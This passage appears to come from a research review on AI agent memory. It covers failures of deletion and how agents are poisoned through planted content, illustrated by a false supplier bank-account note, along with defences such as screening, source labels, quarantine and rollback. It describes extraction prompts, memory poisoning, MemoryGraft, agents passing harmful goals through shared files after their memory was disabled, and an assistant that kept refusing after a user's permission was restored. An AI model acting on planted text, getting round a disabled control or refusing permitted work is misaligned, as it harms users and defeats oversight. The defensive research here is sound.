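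Deleting a memory entry does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. If the training data included a personal detail, the weights can still retain it.

### Five commercial agents after full deletion

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested whether users can make five commercial agents forget them: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. They invented two people with 83 personal attributes each, from home address to medical history, and ran about 3,800 sessions on free accounts in June and July 2026. They chose rare values for these attributes so that a correct answer would suggest memory rather than a lucky guess.

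The agents learned the details in one of two ways. In the ordinary condition, the invented user mentioned them while asking for help with everyday tasks and never asked the agent to remember anything. In the other, the user asked for help with a pasted text, such as an email, that happened to contain phrases like "remember this".

The researchers first deleted the chats but left the saved memories in place. In the ordinary condition, direct questions such as "Do you remember my blood type?" revealed more of the attributes than the agents' memory pages displayed, by an average of 21 percentage points. The gap was 35 points for Copilot and zero for Claude. With pasted text, the average gap was 26 points. Users who delete entries one by one from the memory page will miss any that it doesn't show.

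The researchers then deleted the saved memories as well, waited 48 hours and asked again. They also tried three kinds of adversarial prompt: a task that needed the detail, an urgent request to complete a sentence, and an invented scenario that appealed to trust and time pressure. The table gives the share of answers that disclosed the detail.

| Agent | Ordinary chats, direct questions | Ordinary chats, adversarial prompts | Pasted text, direct questions | Pasted text, adversarial prompts |
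|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 6.4% | 28.3% | 9.9% |
| Copilot | 23.8% | 13.7% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| Replika | 13.4% | 12.1% | 17.8% | 18.2% |
| Claude | 0.6% | 0.3% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 0.0% | 2.9% | 7.9% | 3.9% |

Copilot's results are the strangest because the effect of deleting its saved memories differed so much between conditions. In the ordinary condition, deletion barely reduced disclosure in answer to direct questions, from 24.8 to 23.8 percent. With pasted text, it reduced disclosure from 33.3 to 1.9 percent. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which may come from a fault or delay in particular accounts.

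Jarin and colleagues conclude that all five agents leak information after it is deleted. The evidence is strong for ChatGPT and Replika, and for Copilot in the ordinary condition. For example, ChatGPT's responses still mentioned a user's ulcerative colitis and H-1B work visa approval, details that are unlikely to be guesses.

The smaller figures are much less certain, because the paper describes no control accounts that had never received the details. Some attributes, such as gender, have few likely values, so an agent without the details will sometimes guess them correctly. The AI judge that labelled the answers also made some errors, with 99 percent accuracy on a sample that people had checked. Each direct-question figure is based on about 500 answers (83 attributes, two invented people and three repetitions). Claude's 0.6 percent is about three answers, while a judge with a 1 percent error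 rate would mislabel about five. The figures of 5.0 percent for Claude and 7.9 percent for Gemini are harder to dismiss, but only a control account could show how much of them is guesswork.

The products also differed in ways that make a ranking unreliable. In the ordinary condition, Claude had stored 31 percent of the attributes and ChatGPT 81 percent, so Claude had less to delete. Gemini's option to delete all memories was unavailable during the test, and the researchers could delete only its activity history. The 48-hour wait may also have been too short for some systems, in which case the study would have counted slow deletions as failures.

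### Comparing with an agent that never knew

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing control. The researchers wrote profiles of invented users, each with a secret code, and ran every profile twice. In one run, the agent received the secret, the software summarised the agent's records, and the researchers deleted the original message. In the other, a neutral message replaced the secret and everything else stayed the same. Both agents then answered the same question about the secret.

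The measure is a subtraction:

ΔRec = Rec(exposed, then deleted) − Rec(never exposed)

Rec is the share of profiles in which the agent gives the exact secret. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, recovered 136 of 200 secrets after deletion and none of 200 in the control runs, so the difference in Rec (ΔRec) was 0.68. On a second set of 200 profiles, with kinds of secret and wording not used in the first, ΔRec was 0.64.

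The "summary" in this test was a word-for-word copy of the records, so it was certain to contain the secret. The two-thirds figure therefore reflects how often the model found the secret and returned it in the required format. When the software kept no summaries, nobody recovered anything.

A second experiment is more informative because no complete copy of the secret survived, so a search of the memory store for it would have found nothing. Each secret consisted of a region, a word and a number, which the researchers stored in separate records along with a public rule for combining them. Three small models rebuilt the exact secret in 62 to 99 percent of cases, compared with zero in the controls. When the researchers left out the number, no model recovered the whole secret, but the region and the word each still appeared in at least 66 percent of replies.

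Recovery fell to zero when the software removed every summary it had traced to the deleted message and rebuilt those that also drew on other records. This is the study's most encouraging result but also its most artificial, because the software had a complete record of which sources each summary came from. Saleh and colleagues call it an idealised upper bound. They also used only made-up codes and exact matches. Their results establish that deleting the source is not enough, but can't be used to predict how often a commercial product will fail.

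In the same study, the scoring software looked for the secret in the wrong field under one answer format. It gave two of the models an official score of zero, although the secret appeared in 77 of 104 raw replies from one and 78 of 104 from the other. The study also found that when Qwen was allowed to save a secret it had just recovered, later sessions produced that secret in all 76 cases, compared with 64 of 76 otherwise. For Qwen, a single answer revealing the secret after deletion could therefore partly undo the deletion. The other two models showed no consistent effect.

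### Deleting everything made from the note

Real agents write their own summaries, so Ameur and colleagues tested deletion in a system that does the same. They planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations, had a model write summaries and facts from the conversations, and asked the system to forget the original messages. They then simulated an attacker who had stolen every file and every current encryption key.

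| Method of deletion | Secrets recovered, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Deleting the message | 70 |
| Destroying a separate key for each message | 67 |
| Destroying a key on which all derived entries depend | 0 |

The second and third methods are forms of crypto-erasure, which makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying its key. The second method gives each message its own key, so destroying that key makes the message and its backups unreadable. However, the model had already copied most of the secrets into summaries with their own keys. The third method computes each summary's key from the keys of everything in the model's input when it wrote the summary. Destroying a message's key therefore makes every summary and fact derived from that message unreadable, without anyone having to find them first.

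This works only if the software counts everything the model saw as a source. A lighter version linked each entry to the three most similar texts. It left the topic of 13 secrets readable, though not the secrets themselves, because the similarity search had missed the true source.

The drawback is that the agent also loses memories unrelated to the secret. If a user asks the system to forget a random share *p* of all messages, a summary based on *f* messages survives with a probability of about (1 − *p*)^*f*. If *p* is 1 percent, a note based on four messages has a 96 percent chance of surviving (0.99⁴), and a summary based on 100 messages has a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰). In the experiment, forgetting 1 percent of messages destroyed 73 percent of the derived entries when the model summarised whole sessions, and 3.8 percent when it took notes on four messages at a time.

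The system can regenerate the lost summaries from the remaining messages. This restored the quality of the agent's answers and required one model call for each affected session. Short notes are better for a company that expects erasure requests. If the purchasing agent kept a separate note for each supplier email, erasing one employee's details would leave most of its memory intact.

Ameur and colleagues state that the method can't reach information that the user also gave in another message, knowledge already in the model's weights, or copies that left the system before the request.

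### Asking the agent to forget

Many users will simply tell the agent to forget something. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, put 135 such requests into 50 invented conversations and tested six memory systems, along with models given the whole conversation. They also made a version of each conversation without the requests, so that a system would not get credit for forgetting a fact it had never stored.

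No system fully honoured more than two of the 135 forget requests. The strict test required the agent to withhold the fact under five kinds of attack, keep unrelated facts, and remain able to learn similar ones. But even on direct questions about the facts in the requests, the best memory system succeeded only 41 percent of the time. The simplest system stored the forget request as one more memory. LangMem deleted too much when it ran on one of the models, including a street address nobody had asked it to remove.

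Yao and colleagues found a similar weakness within a running session. An instruction to forget seemed to work when they asked one ordinary question, but a set of six differently worded questions extracted the information every time. In one test they also redacted a preference that the user had withdrawn, but the agent still acted on it in 80 percent of episodes without once using the deleted words. The agent's own summary had paraphrased the preference.

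Their remedy is to rerun the session without the information, starting from a point saved before the agent saw it. If the information arrived at step 90 of a 100-step session, the system reruns 11 steps. In their tests, the result was indistinguishable from starting over. But the method assumes the agent has done nothing irreversible in the meantime, such as paying a stranger $48,000.

### Entries marked as revoked

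Some memory products keep old facts and mark them as no longer valid. This suits a company that wants a history, provided the agent stops acting on the old facts. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five such products with pairs of policies. In one pair, the old policy let staff send personal information to outside vendors and the new one forbade it.

When the researchers supplied the policies as plain text, the products failed in three ways. Cognee, langmem and mem0 kept both policies and never recorded that one had replaced the other. Zep recorded some of the revocations but didn't pass that information to the application. Graphiti recorded some and passed the information on, but still returned the revoked policy.

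The researchers then measured the consequences by entering correctly marked records in Graphiti and in mem0, with mem0's usual filter for expired records switched off. Both products ranked the revoked policy first in every test. Across nine models, agents took the action the new policy prohibited in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43 percent. Telling the model to disregard superseded facts reduced the rate only to 37 percent, because the text it received didn't indicate which fact was superseded. Filtering out marked records before the model read them reduced the rate to zero.

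Half of the 43 percent figure comes from a mem0 setting that customers would have to choose, and mem0's normal filter withheld the marked records, so the figure is not a general failure rate for memory products. But a quarantined entry, whether outdated or planted, is safe only if the software checks its label every time it reads the entry.

Shen and colleagues also built a guard that compares the retrieved facts and, when two conflict, withholds the older one. It helps when a product doesn't record revocations, but it sometimes withheld current facts, and on Zep it caught only four of 14 revoked records.

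### When the model has learned the information

Most of the deletion research that Ding and colleagues surveyed concerns model weights rather than agent memory. But a model trained on a fact may repeat it after someone has cleared the memory store, and the agent may then save it again. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this backflow in *Agentic Unlearning* and propose deleting the fact from both the weights and the memory store. Their system first removes the memory entries and whatever derives only from them. It then trains the model further, so that its answers about the deleted material become as uncertain as those of an untrained model.

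In a test on medical exam questions, an eight-billion-parameter model originally answered 89 percent of the targeted questions correctly. Its accuracy was 86 percent after clearing the memory alone, 74 percent after changing the weights alone, and 73 percent after doing both.

Those figures are weak evidence about privacy, because a model can answer a medical question correctly without having seen it before. After the joint deletion, the model scored 92.5 percent on questions from a separate test set. It had become worse at the "forgotten" questions than at new ones, which is suppression and might itself hint at what someone deleted. A more relevant test measures how well an attacker can tell which questions were in the training data, where a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Joint deletion lowered this score from 0.64 to 0.55, while clearing the memory alone lowered it only to 0.62.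 The data contained no real patients' details, so nobody yet knows how well the method would remove a person's diagnosis.

The invented company needs to know whether its provider trains models on its data. If the contract forbids this, the weights should not contain the supplier note. If the provider does train on the data, deleting files won't remove what the model learned from them. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance in which the UK's data protection regulator accepts that erasure may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model.

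### What an operator can truthfully certify

The right to erasure covers personal data, so the company doesn't have to prove that every past effect of the note has disappeared, but it must not claim that an effect is gone without checking.

| Statement | What the company needs in order to make it |
|---|---|
| We deleted the note and its saved versions | The memory service's deletion records |
| We deleted or rebuilt every entry that our records trace to the note | Provenance for each derived entry, recorded when the agent wrote it |
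| The agent did not disclose the deleted details when we tested it | The questions, full replies, date and model version, and ideally a matched agent that never had the note |
| No readable copy remains in our own storage | Checks of databases, indexes and backups, or destroyed keys that covered all of them |
| The information no longer affects the agent in any way | A complete rerun without the information, which is rarely possible once the agent has acted in the outside world |

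The second statement is the most useful, but many companies can't make it because most memory systems don't explicitly record provenance. A company without those records can still delete all the summaries from the relevant period and regenerate them from the messages it keeps. This is crude, but the company doesn't have to guess which summaries contain the employee's name.

A company should also specify which layers it cleaned, because it could describe either of two methods as deletion. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) distinguishes scrubbing only the raw text, which leaves the summaries and old embeddings in place, from replacing the detail in every layer and computing new embeddings.

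Tests can support a certificate but can't replace the deletion records. If the agent discloses nothing when asked 100 independent questions, the true disclosure rate could still be about 3 percent. The company should keep the test sessions out of the agent's memory, since the questions may name the employee.

*Ghost Vectors* proposes a signed, timestamped proof of deletion for encrypted embeddings. The proof can't rule out that someone copied the key or the text before the deletion. Copies may also exist outside the company's systems. In a separate test by Jarin and colleagues, Gemini disclosed stored details to an outside email recipient in 31.9 percent of responses.

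The company could honestly tell the employee in Madrid: "We have deleted the note about you from our agent's memory, along with two summaries that we traced to it through our records. We then asked the agent 100 questions in new sessions, and it disclosed none of the deleted details. We are keeping one restricted copy for a legal dispute. Our backups will expire within 30 days, and we will repeat the deletion if we restore one before then." The company should not promise that the agent has permanently forgotten the information.

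## How is agent memory defended against planted content?

Planted content is text from an untrusted source that enters an agent's memory and steers its later actions. The false supplier note, which began as a stranger's email, is one example. Researchers call this attack memory poisoning. A company can try to keep such text out, limit what the agent may do with it, or remove it once someone notices the damage. These defences differ in how much of the text remains for later examination.

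### How an outsider's text becomes a trusted memory

An attacker can plant content in an agent's memory without access to the memory store, by getting the agent to read it once. Agents read emails, web pages and shared documents as they work, and during or after a session they condense what they have read into notes, which often leave out the source. For example, an email claiming that a supplier has changed banks becomes a note that the supplier has a new account. When the agent searches its memory for that supplier weeks later, it treats the note as prior knowledge.

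*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the purchasing agent's. An attacker puts a payment instruction into a supplier's onboarding document and marks it as valid only through June 30. The agent saves the payment details but not the expiry date, and on July 13 it pays an invoice into an obsolete account.

Software can sometimes recognise planted content that is worded as a command. The Day 1 note is harder to catch because it states an ordinary fact, and genuine suppliers also announce new bank details by email.

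### How often planted content is stored, spreads and takes effect

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed planted text through 155 series of simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. They normally added one piece of an attacker's text to something the agent read in the first session. The agent then continued with ordinary tasks, saving and retrieving memories as it went. The table compares five open-source memory systems on the 93 series that stayed within one setting, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model.

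| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Later tasks in which the agent retrieved it | Retrievals that included later copies | Later tasks on which the agent did what the attacker wanted | Runs with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 40% | 21% | 46% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 18% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 23% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 22% | 8% | 15% |
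| Memora | 98% | 86% | 38% | 20% | 39% |

Four of the five systems almost always stored the planted text, but they differed widely in how often they returned it to the agent. In one Graphiti run, the store held the text word for word, but the facts the agent retrieved did not include it. Staff who checked only what the agent had read would miss the stored copy.

Planted content can spread when an agent acts on a planted entry, because the agent's record of that action can become a new entry with the same content.

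Yang and colleagues also had another model refine the planted text for each memory system, which raised the share of affected runs to between 30 and 71 percent. A fuller memory weakened the attack. When the store already held about 50 harmless conversations and the tasks came from all four settings, the agent did what the attacker wanted on at most 5.3 percent of later tasks, and on none with Letta. With Memora, however, 45 percent of runs still included at least one such task.

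Chen and colleagues also tested memory repair. They ran 310 cases through 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. Whenever an agent stored the planted content, they made two copies of its memory, one for a later task and one for a request to clean up the memory.

| Outcome, averaged over the 24 combinations | Share |
|---|---|
| The planted content persisted in memory | 84.2% of all cases |
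| It went on to cause the specified harm | 50.3% of all cases |
| The clean-up removed it | 86.3% of poisoned cases |
| The clean-up kept every good memory it should have kept | 62.5% of poisoned cases |
| The clean-up did both | 56.1% of poisoned cases |

Agents were better at removing bad entries than at keeping good ones. Results also depended heavily on the agent software. With the same memory system (A-MEM) and the same model (GPT-5.5), full repair succeeded in 93 percent of poisoned cases on one agent program and 24 percent on another. Each case ran only once per combination, so small differences mean little.

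The 50 percent harm rate is higher than the task rates in *MemoryDojo*, probably because Chen and colleagues designed each later task to call up the planted content. Neither study estimates how often attackers succeed against real companies, since both start after the planted text has reached the agent.

### Screening before writing

Microsoft said in June 2026 that Microsoft 365 Copilot uses classifiers to detect malicious instructions and remove them before anything enters memory. Another check compares explicit memory writes with what the user intended.

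Microsoft's guidance for other organisations, *Secure agentic AI systems*, gives examples of data to block from memory, including login credentials, government identity numbers and payment data. An agent that kept payment data out of its memory would have to look up bank details in the accounting system each time, so a false note in memory could not redirect a payment.

Content screening has worked poorly against plausible statements. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested six models as a back-office assistant over 60 simulated sessions, with 150 planted items per model. A keyword filter made no difference, because the notes that persisted were in the agent's own words.

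The models' own caution worked better, but mainly against blunt attacks. The five hosted models together saved something from 34 of 290 bluntly worded planted documents (12 percent) and from 132 of 250 plainly worded ones (53 percent). Caution also kept out legitimate information, as GPT-6 Luna saved none of the eight genuine payout accounts that arrived in outside documents.

In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), planted entries made up 1.2 percent of the stored material but removed two thirds of the benefit of having a memory. The screening that runs before material is written to memory never activated.

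*The Price of Safety* (2026) tested four memory-screening defences on harmless traffic and found no detectable loss of accuracy, though the test could have missed a loss of two to five percentage points. Two of the defences never intervened. A third, which judges memories as the agent retrieves them, withheld memory from 14.9 percent of questions. A manual check of 50 of its removals found that only two were justified.

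A company can also have a person approve each note. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes open-source software that can hide a proposed entry from the agent until a reviewer accepts it, though it doesn't require approval by default. Approval could have stopped the Day 1 note if the reviewer had phoned Madrid, but it would be slow for an agent that writes hundreds of notes a day.

### Source labels, and what they should control

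Microsoft advises developers to label every memory with its source, the identity behind it, the time and the model version. These labels protect against planted content only if they change what the agent does. *Utility Under Attack* tested using the source only to raise or lower an entry's rank in search results, and found this statistically indistinguishable from no defence.

Motwani compared two stronger versions. In one, each entry shown to the model was labeled trusted or untrusted, but the model could ignore the label. In the other, the software around the model enforced the labels, so an untrusted entry could not start an action. If a payment depended on an untrusted entry, the software showed the user the value and its source and prompted the user to confirm. The table gives the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action.

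| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

For four models, showing the label was almost enough. But a company may not know how its model treats labels, and an update could change that, so enforcement is safer. The remaining 5 percent for Llama came from confirmations by a simulated user who wrongly approved one bad value in ten. With a user who approved half of them, the figure rose to 15 percent.

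Motwani also measured how enforcement affects ordinary use, when there is no attacker. Each run contained 15 genuine facts from outside documents and 105 requests with a known right answer. With enforcement, every model completed 86 percent of requests correctly without involving the user, compared with 89 to 100 percent with no defence. Each fact required one exchange with the user, after which the software stored it as the user's own statement. The number of exchanges therefore grows with the number of new outside facts, not the number of requests. A company whose suppliers seldom change banks would see few interruptions.

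Showing labels without enforcing them hindered the most cautious models more. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku completed only 70 to 75 percent of requests without help. When the software merged a user's answer with an untrusted entry on the same topic, the result became untrusted and the agent asked again. Of Gemini's 155 exchanges with the user, 80 concerned something the user had already supplied.

These results are a best case because the planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defence, and the simulated user always knew the right answer. A real employee asked to confirm the supplier's account number might check it against the fraudster's email.

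### Expiry and quarantine

Expiry limits how long planted content can stay in memory, but it also deletes facts that nobody has needed yet. Motwani's software removed untrusted entries after 20 sessions. With no attacker present, the enforced defence as a whole added one to four percentage points, depending on the model, to the share of requests for which the right detail was missing.

If the purchasing agent ran one session a day, a 20-session limit would not have removed the Day 1 note before the agent used it on Day 20, because the note would have been only 19 sessions old. A ten-session limit would have removed it in time. But it would also have removed the correct details of any supplier who invoices monthly, if those details had also come by email and nobody had confirmed them.

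Tests by Shen and colleagues showed that quarantine works only if the software checks for the quarantine mark every time it retrieves an entry. Source labels can't replace that check, because the revoked policies in those tests came from the organisation itself and so would have passed any check of origin.

Microsoft recommends treating a stored memory as a candidate to consider, not as established truth, and checking it for relevance, age and malicious content when the agent retrieves it. Microsoft acknowledges that these checks slow the agent down.

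### Finding the harmful entry after an incident

Staff can quarantine an entry only once they know which one caused the harm. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, propose a way to find it by replaying the incident. They remove one retrieved memory, run the agent again and compare the results:

influence of memory *m* = harm in the original run − harm in the run without *m*

Harm is 1 if the bad outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent stops paying the wrong account once the supplier note is removed, the note's influence score is 1. A planted memory can still score 0 if another planted entry supports the same action. Tan and colleagues therefore add a second score for memories that contradict others on similar subjects. They weight the influence score at 0.6 and the contradiction score at 0.4, then delete the entries with the highest combined scores.

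Tests of the method covered question answering and online shopping, with planted entries making up 15 to 20 percent of the memory store. Before the clean-up, 50 to 83 percent of attacks succeeded. Afterward, none succeeded in five of the six combinations of task and model, and 10 percent succeeded in the sixth. Deleting the same number of memories at random barely helped.

The method has two weaknesses. Between 19 and 40 percent of attacks still succeeded on the same tests with influence weights of 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6, so a company could not assume that 0.6 would suit its own agent. The method also failed when planted entries reached about a quarter of the store, because they supported one another and no longer looked unusual. Tan and colleagues suggest rolling back or cleaning the whole store in such cases. The purchasing agent's single false note is much easier to catch, particularly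 if an older note contains the supplier's real account number.

Replay is most reliable when a log records which memories the agent retrieved, because a list of operations doesn't show whether a recalled memory was planted. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes two compromised sessions whose logs both show the agent recalling a fact, drafting an email and sending it. In one, the recalled fact was the planted rule. In the other, the fact was harmless, and a rule that reached the agent by another route caused the email. In the paper's experiment, the agent recalled harmless decoy facts before sending the email in 12 of 40 successful attacks.

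Microsoft recommends logging every time a memory is created, read, changed or deleted, along with the memory's source, but its own product, Copilot, logs less. In June the company said that Copilot records memory updates in an organisation's audit logs, although the product documentation had stated that memory actions create no log entries. An update event shows that a memory changed, but not that the agent later relied on it. Tracing a memory from its source to its later influence is a stated goal of Microsoft's.

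### Targeted deletion and rollback

Deleting a planted entry usually works if staff know which entry to remove, but they may not know about every one. In *MemPoison* (2026), removing the planted entry from the store and running retrieval again restored clean behaviour in more than 90 percent of cases where the agent had been following it.

Munirathinam compared seven clean-up procedures that did not start with a list of the bad entries. The test planted 30 entries of five classes (direct, laundered, entangled, dormant and procedural) and scored each procedure with this formula:

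score = 2*RU* / (*R* + *U*) × *S*

*R* measures how much of the planted content the procedure removed, *U* how much useful memory it kept, and *S* how well the removal lasted. The fraction is the harmonic mean of *R* and *U*, which is low whenever either is low. Doing nothing scores zero because *R* is zero, and wiping the store scores zero because *U* is zero. A procedure that removed 80 percent of the planted content, kept everything useful and let nothing return would score 0.89.

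On Munirathinam's benchmark, the best procedure deleted everything from untrusted sources and scored 0.64. Detectors of suspicious content scored 0.036 because they check for signs of injected commands and leaked secrets, not for plausible false statements. Munirathinam built both the benchmark and the software it tests, so the ranking needs independent confirmation, but it is consistent with Motwani's results. After Motwani withdrew every document that had carried planted content, unlabelled stores still held between 67 and 93 percent of the saved items, while labelled stores held none.

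Deleting entries by source can remove good ones too. Motwani's software labelled notes by session, so deleting the notes from a planted document would also have deleted any genuine facts the agent noted in the same session.

Entries in the entangled class contain a planted instruction inside an otherwise legitimate memory from a trusted source, so deleting one also deletes something true. The only automatic procedure that worked on them was wiping the store. Munirathinam's software quarantines these entries for a person to review. Deletions of other entries are reversible by default, and staff can preview them first.

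*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that a claim of recovery should specify which derived entries were repaired and tested and which remain inaccessible. Rollback partly avoids this problem by returning the whole store to a point before the attack, but it discards everything the agent has learned since then unless the company replays the later sessions.

In *Selective Revocation and Replay*, Uyar compared rollback and replay with a narrower repair that revokes everything derived from the bad source and reruns only the affected writing steps. On a store of separate notes, both methods removed the attack and preserved 75 percent of the good information tested. After the attack was discovered, rollback took 17 model calls and the narrower repair took nine, compared with eight for no repair. On rolling summaries, the narrower repair could not safely separate good information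 from bad and reverted to rollback every time. The tests were small and assumed that staff already knew the bad source and had a complete record of what the agent derived from it.

Rollback can also restore permissions that someone has since withdrawn. Ding and colleagues therefore argue that a rollback must not give an agent more authority or a wider scope. If the company rolled its whole agent back to before Day 1, it would need to check that a manager who left on Day 10 could not approve payments again.

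### The Day 1 note under each defence

| Defence | What it keeps, changes or destroys | Effect on the Day 1 note |
|---|---|---|
| Screening before writing | Keeps rejected text out of memory, so there may be no note to examine | A search for hidden commands would probably miss it, but a ban on storing payment data would block it |
| Approval before writing | Holds the note until a person decides, and may delete it if they reject it | Works if the reviewer checks with the supplier by another route |
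| Source label with enforced limits | Keeps the text and its source, but changes what the agent may do with it | The agent must ask before paying on Day 20 |
| Expiry | Destroys true and false entries at the same age | Depends on the limit and how often the agent runs |
| Quarantine | Keeps the text, but stops the agent from reading it | Prevents further payments from Day 25 |
| Deletion by source | Removes or hides everything traced to the email, including anything true | Removes the note and any summaries that the records link to it |
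| Rollback | Restores an earlier store, then discards or rebuilds later entries | Removes the note, along with other notes made since Day 1 unless staff rebuild them |

Staff can trace the note to the email through the Day 1 session, even without a source label. After exporting the evidence for the likely lawsuit, they should search every later note for the false account number.

This clean-up would be hardest if the agent had added the false account number to an older note that also contained the supplier's genuine delivery terms. Deleting the whole note would remove the false number but might leave the agent ordering on the wrong terms. An employee could instead check that no later changes were worth keeping, then fetch the version from before Day 1 and write its content back.

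## Does memory kept for accountability conflict with memory kept safe?

Writing an old version back over a corrupted note repairs the agent's memory. But if staff don't save the corrupted text first, they lose the best record of what misled the agent. A company has to be able to explain what its agent did, and it also has to stop the agent from doing it again. The argument that these aims conflict is that they call for opposite properties in the same memory:

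| | Memory kept as evidence | Memory the agent can safely act on |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Complete, including mistakes and hostile text | Selective, so that an outsider's text has fewer ways in |
| Changes | Fixed, so that nobody can tidy the story afterwards | Correctable as soon as someone finds an error |
| Lifetime | Long, because a dispute may start months later | Short, because facts go out of date and planted ones can lie dormant |

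*Right to History* (2026) makes the strongest demand for evidence, arguing that people are entitled to a "complete, verifiable, tamper-evident record of every agent action" on their own hardware. On safety, *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that aggressively saving and retrieving memories, which helps agents with long tasks, also exposes them to more poisoning.

*LEDGER* (2026) measures the drawbacks of both keeping and overwriting old facts. When a model was given the full history of a changing set of facts, the material contained the right value in 91.7 percent of tests but was free of wrong values in only 21.9 percent. Mem0, which overwrites old facts, correctly answered only 27 of 93 questions about an earlier date, compared with 74 for the full history. Another 27 of its answers gave a later value. The model only answered questions, so the study measures which facts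 reach an agent, not what the agent does with them.

### Purging the entry or leaving it readable

The conflict is sharpest just after someone finds a planted entry. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists resetting the memory and purging the conversation history among the ways to contain an attack on a model with memory. The same table advises making forensic copies before containment, which matters because a responder can't copy the data after purging it.

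Microsoft recommends containment before investigation. Its examples of containment are disabling a feature, applying a content filter and throttling access, none of which deletes anything. Although this seems to reverse the earlier order, staff can follow both pieces of advice by stopping the agent, copying the evidence and only then purging.

The copy also makes the purge more thorough. To find summaries that repeat the false bank details, staff need the false account number, which they may no longer have if they deleted the note first. They also need the copy to restore anything removed by mistake. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic clean-up may remove useful memories.

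Leaving the entry in place preserves the text but leaves the agent unsafe. Adding a correction beside it may not help, because in tests by Shen and colleagues, the stores that returned both versions ranked the old one first.

### Refused and expired entries

Screening can keep planted text out of memory without anyone learning of the attack. Five refused emails from one sender would be a useful warning, but only if the software recorded the refusals. Reviewers could also use that record to check whether the screen was blocking genuine suppliers.

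Munirathinam's approval software records refusals as well as approvals, along with the reviewer, the time and an optional reason. It can learn to approve familiar kinds of entry automatically, but it still logs each decision. If the company also keeps the refused text, however, it has stored the hostile content, and perhaps personal data, that the review was supposed to keep out.

Screening can also let harmful entries through. *MemPoison* describes entries that look harmless individually but do damage in combination, and others that stay dormant until an ordinary event triggers them. Staff may therefore need a record of which entries passed, and why, long after the screening.

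Deleting notes after a set number of sessions can destroy the evidence without preventing the harm. With one session a day and a 20-session limit, the false note would still be in place for the Day 20 payment but would be gone from the live store before staff looked for it on Day 25.

Some memory stores instead keep the entries that the agent uses often or has used recently. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that such rules may keep hostile entries while discarding legitimate ones. Under a rule based on recent use, the store would keep the false note longer because the agent used it to make the payment on Day 20.

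### A log that the agent can search

Keeping a complete activity log is safe only if the agent can't use it as memory. Suppose staff delete the false note on Day 25 but let the agent search its log. When the supplier's next invoice arrives, the agent looks up how it paid the last one and finds a completed payment to the account ending 4471. The log entry is accurate, but the agent could follow it and pay that account again. Lin and colleagues describe an attack called MemoryGraft that exploits the same reliance on past actions by planting false records of successes for the agent to imitate.

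Old memory entries can mislead an agent even when no one attacks it. Lin and colleagues cite work on an assistant that kept refusing a request after someone restored the user's permission, because it relied on its own earlier refusal.

Disabling the memory feature doesn't necessarily close this route. In another study that Lin and colleagues review, researchers instructed agents to pursue harmful goals and then disabled their memory interface. Some agents passed the goals on through shared files instead. Any file an agent can open may act as memory, so a company has to use permissions to block the agent's access to the log.

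### The case against a conflict

The first two problems and the last arise because the agent can read whatever the company holds. Accountability requires the company to keep a copy of the false note after Day 25, and safety requires that the agent be unable to read it. A single memory folder that the agent can read can't meet both requirements, but the company can keep the note in a second store that the agent can't open. That store can also hold refused and expired entries, which a single folder would lose.

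Shen and colleagues come closest to testing this. They ran mem0 twice on identical data and changed only whether it returned expired records. When it did, the agent's choice switched from safe to unsafe in 39 of 81 scenario-model pairings, and it never switched the other way. Both runs stored the same records, so storage alone did not cause the harm. Most of the records were an organisation's own outdated policies, so the experiment is better evidence about how the harm arises than about how well separating stored records from returned ones would withstand an attacker.

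Lin and colleagues build the same separation into their definition of a correct rollback:

L(rollback(*M*ₜ, *t*₀)) = *P*ₜ(L(*M*ₜ₀))

*M*ₜ is the memory at time *t*, and L is the live part that serves the agent. *P*ₜ applies the erasure and access rules in force at time *t*. After a rollback to an earlier time *t*₀, the live memory must match what it was then, except for anything those rules now exclude. The rollback does not revert the audit history. If the company rolled back to the day before Day 1, the agent would lose the false note, but investigators could still see that it had existed.

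Provenance and version history can serve both accountability and safety. In Ding and colleagues' proposed model, new entries wait in quarantine until software has checked their source and authority. An update replaces the old entry but preserves its history. Deletion leaves a marker called a tombstone, which must also reach every copy derived from the entry. An auditor uses the links between entries and actions to explain a payment, and staff use the same links to find what else they need to repair. Ding and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which a memory that kept an outdated conclusion without its source was worse than an empty memory, because the agent could no longer correct the conclusion.

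Source labels can also restrict what the agent does. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes that an entry's authority should depend on its true origin, as recorded by trusted software. The label that lets an investigator trace the Day 1 note to an email could therefore also stop the agent from making a payment based on the note.

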